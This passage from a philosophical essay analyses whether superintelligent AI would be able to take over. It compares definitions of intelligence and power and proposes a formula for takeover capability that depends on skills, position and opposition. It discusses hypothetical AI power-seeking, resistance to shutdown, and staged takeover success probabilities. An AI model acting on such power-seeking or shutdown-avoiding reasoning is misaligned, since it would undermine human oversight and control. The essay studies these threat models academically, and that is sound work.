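If both skills start at 1, both grow as e^(kt), just as the single quantity did, so explosive growth doesn't require intelligence to be one thing. Now suppose a third skill c, such as handling people, also starts at 1 but gets only a hundredth as much help from programming (dc/dt = 0.01ka). By the time c has doubled, a and b have grown about a hundredfold. If programming doesn't help with people at all, c stays at 1. These numbers are invented, and real growth could stall for many reasons. But explosive growth in the skills used for AI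 research could improve other skills quickly, slowly or not at all, and some of those other skills are on Bostrom's list of superpowers.

The same commenter suspected that a few features of the mind might account for nearly all our reasoning ability. He gave the example of the writer Tim Ferriss, who picked up languages, invested successfully and wrote a bestseller by using a handful of rules about how to learn. Another reader suggested that many people try rules like these, that we hear from the few who succeed, and that their stories may have little to do with why they succeeded. One man's career can't settle the question, but larger neural networks got better at translation, programming and exams together, which is stronger evidence for the commenter's view, at least for those skills.

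The takeover argument also doesn't depend on every row of the table. Quick improvement matters to Bostrom because it could let one system get far ahead of all its rivals, but many AI systems might take over together after decades of steady progress. And a machine with an ordinary goal can be dangerous if that goal conflicts with human control.

Only the superpowers row of Fodor's table bears on the power premise, and its one favourable entry, for intelligence as breadth, supports that premise less than it seems to. Strategising, hacking and manipulating people are all cognitive tasks, so in this sense a superintelligence has these powers by definition, and the existence premise already contains them. The table has no row for the remaining step, from the superpowers to a decisive strategic advantage, which isn't true by definition in any of Fodor's senses of intelligence.

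### General and instrumental intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a similar charge with two senses of intelligence. They reconstruct the standard argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

They take the argument to conclude that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction. The claim about control combines the existence premise and the power premise. The claim about goals is the orthogonality thesis.

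Müller and Cannon think both claims are true, each in its own sense. The claim about control uses "intelligence" to mean general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it. The orthogonality thesis uses it to mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. Even *General purpose intelligence*, a defence of the thesis, grants that "intelligence" has too many connotations and that "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality" would be better. Substituting one of these terms is a useful check on the takeover argument, because "a highly efficient system would be out of human control" sounds much less obvious than the original claim.

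If the two claims use different senses of "intelligence", the argument is invalid. Müller and Cannon argue that even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, the orthogonality thesis would hold only for the instrumental part. They also argue that if both claims use the same sense, one of them is false.

If "intelligence" means general intelligence, it isn't clear that any level of it can be combined with any goal. People can reflect on their goals and give them up. Someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could come to wonder whether it was worth doing. A machine that greatly exceeds our cognitive performance should be able to do the same.

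Suppose instead that "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence. Programs such as AlphaZero are already superhuman at finding ways to win at chess and Go, and they threaten nobody, because they have no information about the world beyond the board. A chess machine would become dangerous only if it noticed that it could win more games by seizing the electricity supply or killing its opponents. To notice this, it would have to step outside what Müller and Cannon call the "frame" of the game. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out which problem matters now and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They argue that a machine that could shift frames as the general does would have the wider kind of intelligence that lets us question our goals. They find it arbitrary to suppose that a vastly improved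 Go program could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but couldn't think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

The mathematician Olle Häggström denies that "intelligence" has two senses to confuse. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he argues that all intelligence can be seen as instrumental, since he can't think of any aspect of it that wouldn't serve some goal. He also points out that calling a thought "accessible" to an agent can mean either that the agent can consider it or that the agent can conclude it is true. A superintelligent Go player could consider whether killing everyone would be bad. But greater intelligence doesn't make every conclusion easier to reach. For example, a more intelligent agent would find it harder to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If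 "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the machine will correctly conclude that killing everyone isn't bad in itself.

Häggström thinks such a machine could reflect on its goal but would rarely change it, because it would judge any new goal by the one it already has. If a machine that wants paperclips considers whether to care about ecosystems instead, it will compare how many paperclips each choice leads to, and will usually keep its goal. He describes an exception in which a stronger AI threatens to smash the machine unless it switches to preserving ecosystems, and promises a mountain of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The machine then switches because doing so leads to more paperclips.

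He concedes that this reasoning would fail if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels such an agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but gives it some probability, which lowers the risk without removing it.

Nearly all of this dispute is about the motive premise. Whether a Go machine could come to care about promises doesn't affect how well it would do against an army. Müller and Cannon accept the power premise because "it is hard to control entities which are more intelligent than humans", which is no more of an argument than Müller's earlier phrase "given their superior intelligence". The motive premise can also be true even if the full orthogonality thesis is not. It only requires that a generally intelligent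 agent might want control over others, and many people who were able to reflect on their goals have still invaded their neighbours.

The point about frames does bear on power, because a system that can't see beyond its given task has almost no takeover capability, however good it is at the task. But we could test whether a system looks for solutions outside the task without first settling whether it could develop an ethics. Noticing that a bribe would win the game takes knowledge of the world and of other people, but human cheats can do it without doubting that the game is worth winning.

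Häggström's defence creates a new problem when it is applied to power. He says that enough instrumental intelligence is just what a machine would need to turn the world into paperclips, "because achieving goals is exactly what instrumental intelligence is defined to be good at". This is close to the definition that led Patel to rank Stalin as the most intelligent person who ever lived. Using this one sense in every premise removes the equivocation, but it exposes the argument to the tautology objection. To avoid both objections, a defender of the argument needs a sense of "intelligence" in which machines are demonstrably improving and which doesn't already include winning.

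### Whether "superintelligence" means anything

Other critics doubt that any such sense exists. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the popular picture of a line running from simpler animals through humans to superintelligent machines. They say that intelligence isn't well defined, especially when we compare species, and that we can't measure it on a one-dimensional scale. They would rather study power directly. In *AGI is not a milestone*, a post on the AI as Normal Technology newsletter, they complain that people who worry about catastrophe often conflate capabilities with power.

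The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make the fullest case against a single scale of intelligence in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They imagine constructing one by listing the types of cognitive task, deciding how much each should count, measuring a system's performance on all of them and combining the results into one number. One model might give the system a score of 3.56, but there would always be another, about as plausible, that gave it a very different score, and any choice between them would be arbitrary.

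Even the list of tasks would reflect our own interests. People can't sense electrical fields in water or dodge softballs while hovering in the air, and we don't usually count this against our intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think of intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. They describe AI as "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns not found in people. A system may show great insight and then make a mistake few people would, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle. They propose that we give up the scale that runs from "narrow AI" through "artificial general intelligence" to "superintelligence".

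Their argument is strong against anyone who draws an exponential curve with "intelligence" on the vertical axis. As they say, intelligence can't grow exponentially unless we can put intelligences in a linear order. But Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't require a linear order, because we can compare two minds domain by domain without adding up the results.

Häggström makes a similar move in a footnote. He accepts that intelligence has many dimensions, and says that to increase it is to gain on one or more of them without losing on any other. We can rank some pairs of minds in the same way. Let m₁, m₂ and so on be a machine's scores on various abilities, let h₁, h₂ and so on be a person's, and let w₁, w₂ and so on be whatever positive weights we choose. If the machine has the higher score on every ability, then

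w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … > w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

for every choice of weights. Model X and Model Y may disagree about how far ahead the machine is, but not about whether it is ahead. Mathematicians call this a partial order, because it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked.

The phrase "virtually all domains" in Bostrom's definition complicates matters slightly, because it allows the machine to be worse than people at something. Suppose the machine scores 10 on nine abilities and 0 on a tenth, and a person scores 1 on all ten. The person has the higher weighted average only if the tenth ability gets more than 90 per cent of the weight. But whether the machine meets the definition depends on what counts as one ability. If we split the tenth into a thousand, the machine no longer exceeds us in virtually all domains. Like most definitions, this one is vague in borderline cases, but a machine far enough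 ahead would satisfy it on any reasonable way of counting.

When Chilson and Schwitzgebel turn to what will happen, they seem to agree that the word has a meaning. They consider a system with a mixed profile much more likely than one that outperforms us at virtually all intellectual tasks, and nobody can judge an outcome less likely without some idea of what it would be. Their objection here is really to the existence premise. They argue that machines are built differently from us, so we will probably keep some strengths that machines lack. That may be right, but it doesn't tell us which strengths we will keep, and an advantage at spotting lies would be more comforting than one at peeling eggs.

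### Jumbo jets and lamp posts

The reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, relies on a joke paper. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), released on April Fools' Day, presents seven arguments that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One is that "human-level largeness" is meaningless, since it might refer to height, weight, volume or the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. Another is that a machine and a human together will always be larger than the machine alone, which parodies the hope that people working with AI will always outperform AI alone.

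In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project raises more puzzles about size, such as whether a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, and whether a hot-air balloon has negative size. It recommends ignoring such cases and saying with confidence that a jumbo jet is larger than a human. It treats intelligence the same way. There may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was definitely smarter than a tree shrew. If the world contained only tree shrews and Mozart was due to arrive in a few years, it would be useful to say that something more intelligent was coming.

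A comparison with size is a good reply to the claim that superintelligence is meaningless. A jumbo jet is longer, wider, taller and heavier than a person, so people who disagree about how to measure size can still agree that the jet is bigger. A machine with a similar lead across mental abilities would be just as clearly more intelligent than us.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves compare people with machines, one ability at a time. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because they think trained people are already close to the limit. The AI Futures Project answers that earlier observers would have put the limit in the wrong place. Someone writing in 1980 might have thought professional pundits were as good as forecasters could get, before researchers identified "superforecasters"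 who did better. The two sides can test this disagreement without agreeing on a scale of intelligence. They also share enough vocabulary to have written a joint article, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in which they agree that AI will be a normal technology before "strong AGI", their term for a much more capable kind of system.

The analogy is less helpful when a system is far ahead of humans on some abilities and behind on others. Garfinkel and colleagues mention this case in a footnote, where they admit that lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions". A lamp post is much taller than a person but also narrower. We can ask whether it will fit in a lift without deciding whether it is larger overall. Similarly, we can ask whether an uneven AI system has the strengths a takeover would need and whether its weaknesses would get in the way.

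A system's average ability can be a poor guide to its chance of taking over. How much a weakness matters depends on whether the system can find a way round it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a takeover has five stages and every stage must succeed. A system with a 99 per cent chance at each of the first four stages but only a 5 per cent chance at the last would succeed about 4.8 per cent of the time. Making it perfect at the first four would raise this only to 5 per cent. A system with an 80 per cent chance at every stage would succeed about 33 per cent of the time. But if the first system could pay people to do what it does badly, and this raised its chance at the last stage to 50 per cent, its overall chance would rise to about 48 per cent.

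A lopsided system might also be dangerous without being superintelligent in Bostrom's sense. It could be bad at poetry, cooking and many other things people care about and still be very good at breaking into computers. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that one absurd mistake doesn't show that a system lacks other abilities, and that a high IQ test score doesn't show that it has them. Opponents could exploit its odd weaknesses, much as researchers can fool an image classifier with changes too small for people to see, but its strengths could be odd too. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, warns that we may be caught off guard if we expect AI to become just like us before it surpasses us.

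Even if a superintelligent agent exceeded humans in intelligence as clearly as a jumbo jet exceeds its pilot in size, the power premise would remain unproved. The jet weighs thousands of times as much as the pilot, but the pilot steers it. Intelligence surely has more to do with control than size does, but the analogy doesn't show how much more. Mozart's superiority over tree shrews doesn't show this either. Alone in a forest in Borneo, he would have had little to fear from their plans, but he would have found it very hard to make them do anything.

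## Defining intelligence and power separately

The power premise could avoid the tautology objection if we defined intelligence without including winning, and power without including cleverness. How far intelligence leads to power would then be a factual question. Computer scientists and philosophers have proposed several definitions of each, and most of them keep the two separate. But a definition that separates intelligence from power can't also guarantee that a very intelligent agent will be powerful.

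### Intelligence without the resources

The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The words "computational part" distinguish this from Patel's first definition. Getting a piano upstairs takes strong friends or the money to hire movers, as well as a computational part, which is working out how to turn the piano on the landing.

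McCarthy's definition leaves open what counts as having a goal. Matuschak's *Rich Sutton* summarises an essay in which Sutton considers whether a thermostat is trying to achieve anything. Sutton follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in saying that a system has a goal when it is more useful to understand it by its outcomes than by its mechanism. It is more useful for someone living in the house to think of the thermostat as trying to keep the rooms warm, but a technician repairing it does better to think about its wiring. Whether a system has a goal therefore depends partly on who is trying to understand it. This barely weakens the power premise, which is about what a system could do if it tried and so already assumes a system that we would describe as trying.

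A more serious difficulty is that people can hire others to think for them as well as to do physical work. A president has thousands of officials who read, calculate and plan on his behalf, and their work is as computational as his own. If we count it as part of his intelligence, then holding office makes him more intelligent, and we have again mixed skill with position.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest proponents of the modern takeover argument, measures intelligence relative to the resources an agent uses. *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*, a chapter of an online book, restates his approach with an example. If Bill Gates gives you ten billion dollars, you become much better at achieving your goals in a wide range of environments, but nobody would say you had become more intelligent. The chapter therefore divides an agent's ability to achieve its goals across many environments,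 which it calls "optimization power", by the resources the agent used. The result is "efficient cross-domain optimization".

Taken literally, the division overcorrects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an heiress with $10 billion achieves 100 units of whatever she wants and a student with $1,000 achieves 1 unit. The student gets 100,000 times as much per dollar, but that doesn't make him 100,000 times as intelligent, because the first thousand dollars buy food and rent and the last billion buys very little. The heiress could also raise her score enormously by giving away nearly all her money. The repair suggested for Patel's definition, comparing agents from the same starting point, needs no division.

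Legg and Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), object to including limited resources in a definition of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Their objection concerns the resources an agent thinks with, whereas the example of Gates's gift concerns those it acts with. In people, the skull separates the two, but money can buy chips that let an AI system think for longer or run more copies of itself. We can count the hardware as part of the system or as part of its position, as long as we are consistent. If we include a giant data centre when judging how intelligent a system is, we can't then assume that the system will still have it once the owners have turned against it.

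### Skill and the ability to learn it

François Chollet separates intelligence from skill as well as from money. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, allowing for its priors (what its makers built in), its experience (how much it has practised) and the tasks' generalisation difficulty (how far they differ from anything it has practised). If two people reach the same standard at a new card game, one after ten hands and the other after ten thousand, the quicker learner is more intelligent. Chollet regards skill as only the output of intelligence, because a system with unlimited practice or built-in knowledge can become very skilled and still be helpless when the task changes.

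One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about definitions, agrees that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that our broad everyday notion reduces to it. Chollet's tests, the ARC-AGI puzzles, are meant to be easy for people and hard to solve by memorising. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that such tests may measure an aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than intelligence in general. It also finds the opposite fault in definitions based on performance, which can be so loose that existing systems meet them trivially.

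Chollet's definition adds a step to the takeover argument. Intelligence in his sense leads to skill only if the system practises the right things, and the skill then has to lead to control. A fast learner who has never run for office may lose to a slow learner who has run six times. Conversely, a machine that needed a million attempts to become an expert burglar is as good at burglary as one that needed ten, though the faster learner has an advantage when the householder changes the locks. In a long struggle with defenders who keep adapting, efficiency at learning might matter more than the skills a system starts with, but that depends on how fast the defenders adapt.

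### The same test for every agent

Legg and Hutter give the most exact definition. They begin with an informal definition close to Patel's, in which an agent is more intelligent the better it can reach its goals across many different environments, and turn it into mathematics. In their model, the agent repeatedly chooses an action, and the environment responds each time with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent earns a dollar if it correctly guesses how many heads will come up. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one, but an intelligent agent would change its guess if it noticed that the coins were biased.

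Their measure, which they call universal intelligence, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in E.

The symbols have the following meanings.

- π is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives a probability for each observation and reward that might come next. The environment contains the goal, because it hands out the rewards.
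- E is the set of all environments that follow computable rules and whose rewards can never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment. It is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment to a chosen "reference machine", which is an idealised general-purpose computer.
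- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means that we add up the weighted rewards, and Υ is the agent's total score.

An environment with a 5-bit description has a weight of 1/32, and one with a 15-bit description has a weight of 1/32,768, so the simpler one counts 1,024 times as much. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight, and Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person says 10, although a complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor, but some choice of weights is unavoidable.

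The formula scores every agent on the same set of environments, E, so an agent's score doesn't depend on its actual position in the world. To compare a dictator with a filing clerk, we would test both in every environment in E. If one of these simulated a presidential palace with a loyal guard outside the door, both would take the president's role in it. Office, money and allies are all features of the environment μ, so on this definition, acquiring the Red Army did not make Stalin more intelligent.

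Luck doesn't count as intelligence either, because V is the reward an agent can expect, not the reward it happens to get. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note. After a dozen rounds, any sensible player will keep saying yes, without knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who says it in round thirteen. A player too dim to notice the pattern might say no and survive, but the sensible player still made the more intelligent choice. Mills and Beatty likewise define fitness as an expected number of offspring.

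Specialists also score poorly on this measure. IBM's computer Deep Blue was excellent at chess, but chess is only one environment, and not an especially simple one. Deep Blue couldn't do anything else, so its score is very low. A crude program that remembers which actions earned rewards, and usually repeats them, would score higher.

### What a high score leaves out

We live in only one environment, and describing it would take a great many bits. The laws of physics may have a short description, but a full description would also have to cover this planet, its people and the computer running the AI system. Suppose that 1,000 bits were enough, though the true number would be far higher. The actual world's weight would then be 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301), and an agent that failed completely here would lose no more than that from its score. Two agents' scores could therefore agree to hundreds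 of decimal places, although one agent might be able to take over the world and the other might be unable to do simple everyday tasks.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives a more everyday example. The agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter calls AIXI, starts with no specific knowledge of Earth. So Google's self-driving system would be a much safer driver, although it would do worse than AIXI in environments that have nothing to do with driving.

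Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not score very highly on their measure of intelligence either. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms would outperform us across the full range of environments. If so, humans may dominate the planet without having the highest score. That would complicate Bostrom's argument from human dominance, at least if it uses this definition of intelligence.

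An agent that did well in nearly every environment would still be a worrying opponent, because it would presumably learn quickly and plan well, and both would help in a takeover. Legg and Hutter say that agents with very high scores are "extremely powerful and general", and cite a proof that AIXI eventually performs as well as possible in any environment where a general agent could. But no general agent can be sure of doing well in an environment with traps, where one wrong move permanently ruins its chances. A failed coup is usually such a trap. That a high-scoring agent would succeed in a takeover is therefore a prediction, perhaps a good one, and doesn't follow from the definition.

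The weights cause a further problem because K(μ) depends on the reference machine, and a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Switching machines changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, because one machine can always run a translator for the other. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that this protects sequence prediction, where a predictor with an odd reference machine makes only a limited number of extra mistakes. Legg and Hutter conceded that changing the machine could alter how agents rank, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

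Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of weights can have an enormous effect on an agent's score. In one of their constructions, 99.9 per cent of the total weight goes to a single environment, in which the agent's first action determines all its rewards. If it presses the left button, it gets the maximum reward forever, and if it presses the right button, it gets nothing forever. Any agent that begins by pressing left scores more than 0.999, and any agent that begins by pressing right scores less than 0.001, however well or badly it would do elsewhere. Even a fixed difference of 10 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

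Leike and Hutter use similar means to show that any policy a computer could follow, even "do nothing", scores almost the maximum on some reference machine. AIXI gets the maximum score on its own reference machine but can score close to the minimum on another. They conclude that the measure is subjective until someone identifies a "natural" reference machine, and nobody has. One proposal was to require that the machine have a short translator to some standard machine, but then we have to choose the standard. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) still treats the dependence on the reference machine as unresolved, and draws the partial lesson that any natural class of machines must rule out arbitrary weights.

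The machines in these proofs are contrived, and nobody would use them to grade real systems. But the freedom to choose weights revives the tautology objection. If the weights are spread thinly over all environments, a high score doesn't entail any power in the actual world. If nearly all the weight goes to an environment that resembles the Earth in 2026 and rewards agents for ruling it, a high score does entail power, but only because this choice of weights makes "intelligent" mean "likely to end up ruling the Earth".

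In *Extended Intelligence* (2022), the philosopher David Barack and the AI researcher Andrew Jaegle deny that we can separate an agent from its situation. They argue that intelligence belongs to an agent in a context, which may include tools, language and other people. They compare it to a circuit made of a battery, a wire and a socket. The whole circuit has a disposition to light a bulb that none of its parts has alone. They say an agent's performance will generally not carry over to a different context.

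This is a good warning against treating a test result as a fixed property of a machine. But we can still compare two agents in one context, or one agent in two contexts, as long as we say which context we mean. Suppose we swap one battery in a circuit for another and change nothing else. If the bulb lights with only one of them, the difference is due to the batteries, although neither could light anything by itself. We can't infer that the same battery would do better in every other circuit.

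### Power over people and power to do things

The classic definitions of power don't mention intelligence. Bales distinguishes two of them. The political scientist Robert Dahl was concerned with power over others. Roughly, one person has power over another to the extent that he can get her to do things she wouldn't otherwise do. Hanna Pitkin and Peter Morriss were concerned with the power to do things, meaning the capacity to take a broad range of actions. For example, Robinson Crusoe had a fair amount of power to do things before Friday arrived, but no power over anyone.

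Both definitions are about what an agent can do, not what it does. Bales cites the philosopher Philip Pettit, who points out that people can have power over others without ever exercising it. A general who could depose the government tomorrow has power over it even if he spends his whole career obeying orders. The power premise is about having power in this sense, and the motive premise is about whether a system would use it. So years of good behaviour by an AI system wouldn't show that it lacked the power to take over.

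Power over someone need not be bad for them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the players train and where they play, with their consent and for their benefit. He reserves the word "domination" for illegitimate power over others. Dominating someone necessarily disempowers them, but one person can gain power to do things without disempowering anyone else. A researcher who cures cancer and grows rich can do much more than before, and so can the patients.

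Arguments about AI can switch between these meanings of "power", just as they switch between meanings of "intelligence". Somebody might argue that AI systems will gain power, that whenever one party gains power another loses it, and that humans will therefore lose power. Bales points out that this argument is invalid if the systems gain only the power to do things. Anyone making a better argument has to explain how the systems' gain in power would reduce ours. For example, the systems might take land or factories that we need, or use new abilities to force us to obey.

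The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith defines power as whatever "helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives", and Bales adopts the definition. It suits features of an agent's position, such as money or a fleet of ships, which are useful to whoever holds them. But intelligence also helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal, so by this definition it is a form of power too. It follows trivially that a superintelligent system would have a lot of one form of power, but not that it would have enough power overall. A brilliant prisoner also has a lot of one form of power, but guards can still keep him locked up.

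### Power as a feature of a position

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turn the idea of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals into a formula. They imagine an agent moving between states, some of which offer more choices than others. For each state s, they define

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

R is a goal, written as a reward for each state, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. V*(s) is the highest expected total reward that any policy could collect starting from s. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent values later rewards compared with earlier ones. E is the average over a distribution of possible goals. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for starting in s, which the agent did nothing to bring about, and the fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

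POWER is how well a perfect agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. If the value of each state is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, a dead end has a POWER of 1/2, because the agent can only get the value of that state. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two others has a POWER of 2/3, because it can pick the better one.

The answer depends on which goals we include in the average. Turner and colleagues note that if the only goal we include is reaching the dead end, the dead end has the most POWER. They avoid relying on any one distribution over goals by proving results that hold for most distributions. In many environments where someone could shut the agent down, keeping options open is optimal for most goals. These results support the motive premise, but Turner and colleagues make no claim about when such behaviour would become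 plausible in real systems.

V* is the value a perfect player would get, so POWER doesn't depend on who is playing. A grandmaster and a beginner with the same pieces on the same squares have the same POWER. How well an agent does depends on both its ability and its position. Legg and Hutter isolate ability by comparing different agents across the same set of environments. Turner and colleagues isolate position by assuming a perfect agent and comparing the positions it could be in.

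Assuming perfect play can mislead us about how strong a position is, though. Suppose a prisoner is in a cell with a combination lock on the inside of the door. A perfect player, in Turner's sense, makes the best possible moves for the environment as it is, which here means entering the right combination. So under the main definition, if we ignore the few seconds this takes, the locked cell has the same POWER as one with its door open. An actual prisoner who doesn't know the combination is much worse off in the locked cell. Turner and colleagues relax the assumption of perfect play in an appendix.

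### An illustration of skill against position

This invented example assigns values the way Turner does. Each outcome's value is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent can choose between 2 outcomes in the weak position and among 6 in the strong position. The best of n outcomes has an expected value of n/(n + 1), so a perfect chooser expects 2/3, or about 0.67, from the weak position.

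Now put a much less skilful agent in the strong position. Half the time it picks the best outcome, and the other half it picks at random from all six. It expects

0.5 × 6/7 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.68.

It does slightly better than the perfect chooser because its extra options make up for its mistakes.

| Agent | Weak position (2 outcomes) | Strong position (6 outcomes) |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the best | 0.67 | 0.86 |
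| Picks the best half the time, otherwise at random | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Always picks at random | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The margin is narrow enough that a small change in the assumptions reverses it. If the less skilful agent's mistakes always lead to one of the five inferior outcomes, it expects only 0.64, and the perfect chooser does better. The example shows only that position can sometimes outweigh skill.

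The table also shows that neither intelligence nor power is much use alone. An agent that picks at random expects 0.50 however many options it has, and a perfect chooser with only one option would also expect 0.50. Becoming a perfect chooser would raise the less skilful agent's expected result by about 0.08 in the weak position and about 0.18 in the strong one. If the example is any guide, extra intelligence helps a system most when people have already put it in a strong position.

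A believer in the power premise can reply that a clever agent will persuade, earn or steal its way out of the weak position and into the strong one. That may be true, but in the example nobody can change positions, and in the real world someone may be trying to stop the agent from doing so. How easily skill can improve an agent's position depends on the method it uses and on who opposes it.

### Positions that nobody can rank

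In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries from a given position. A lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. His assumptions are more general than those of Turner and colleagues, since he doesn't assume that an agent collects rewards over time.

He defines "wider" in four ways. In the simplest, one position has a wider range than another if it offers everything the other does and something more, as a choice of tea or coffee does compared with tea alone. A stricter version requires the range to be wider in every direction. Extra money might come close to this, if it raises your chance of getting whatever you want. The other two versions are the same, except that they let us relabel the outcomes first, so a choice of tea or coffee also counts as wider than juice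 alone.

Tarsney then supposes that we know nothing about an agent's goals except that it has some. If one position is wider in every direction, such an agent is practically certain to choose it. Under simple inclusion, or the relabelled version of the stricter test, the agent is more likely to choose the wider position than the narrower one. Under relabelled inclusion, we can say only that it is at least as likely to choose the wider position as the narrower one.

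The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow raises his own tautology objection, which is aimed at the motive premise, not the power premise. If we define power as the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without giving anything up, he says, then it is tautological, and therefore uninteresting, that power would be useful. Tarsney accepts that his own simplest results are elementary but argues that they are still informative. For example, they imply that an agent will accept some risk of a bad outcome for the chance of a position that expands its options in every direction. They also apply to survival, because an agent that stays alive can still choose to do nothing, which is the only option it would have if it were dead.

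His most relevant result here is that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and two positions. In the first position, the veto, an agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. In the second, the boost, it can give any one outcome a probability of 3/12, while the other nine have 1/12 each.

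An agent that is happy with every outcome except one should prefer the veto, which guarantees it a good result, over the boost, which gives it a 92 per cent chance of one. An agent that wants only one of the ten outcomes should prefer the boost, which gives it a 25 per cent chance, against 11 per cent with the veto. Which option gives an agent more power therefore depends on what the agent wants. As with intelligence, some pairs are easy to rank by power, but others have no natural order.

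Takeover is one of the easier cases for comparing power. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, so no position can be better for any goal, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. We can therefore recognise overwhelming power without a complete scale, much as we can tell that a jumbo jet is larger than a person.

Someone can have absolute power in Tarsney's sense without having to defeat anyone. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that each would go along with whatever any of the others suggested, so each has absolute power over the toppings. When people want different things and won't give way, a person can get what they want only if the others can't stop them. A definition of the power to take over must therefore specify who would resist.

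### Defining takeover capability

We can now write takeover capability in symbols. Let a be an AI system with a given set of skills, p its starting position and o the opposition it would face. Its takeover capability is then

T(a, p, o) = the probability that a would succeed in taking over if it tried, starting from p, against o.

The system's skills are what it can do on specified tasks under specified conditions. Because a system can be much better at some tasks than others, we should list its skills separately instead of giving a single score. Its position includes its hardware, money, access and allies. The opposition covers the people who would resist, the tools they have and how soon they would notice. Bales points out that people would use whatever AI systems they still controlled, and might ally with some systems against others. Success means full takeover, so causing a disaster or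 briefly seizing a power station doesn't count.

The definition is not circular. It mentions winning, but it doesn't imply that intelligent systems win, since a system could have every skill on the list and a T close to zero.

Writing T with all its parameters also shows that the power premise is ambiguous. "A superintelligent system would be able to take over if it tried" might mean that there is some position from which it could succeed. That is almost certainly true but uninformative, because the position could be one in which the system already has almost complete control. It might instead mean that the system could succeed from every position, which is false, because it could not succeed from a computer that is switched off. The interesting claim, which is stronger than the first and weaker than the second, is that a superintelligent system would have a substantial chance of success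 from the positions it is likely to occupy, against the opposition it is likely to meet.

To assess that claim, we would have to average T over likely situations. Suppose a system would have a 40 per cent chance of success with broad access to money and infrastructure, and a 1 per cent chance if its makers kept it under close guard. If the chance of broad access is 25 per cent, its overall chance of success is 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.01, or about 11 per cent. If its makers are more cautious and the chance of broad access is only 5 per cent, the overall figure falls to about 3 per cent, even though the system is just as intelligent.

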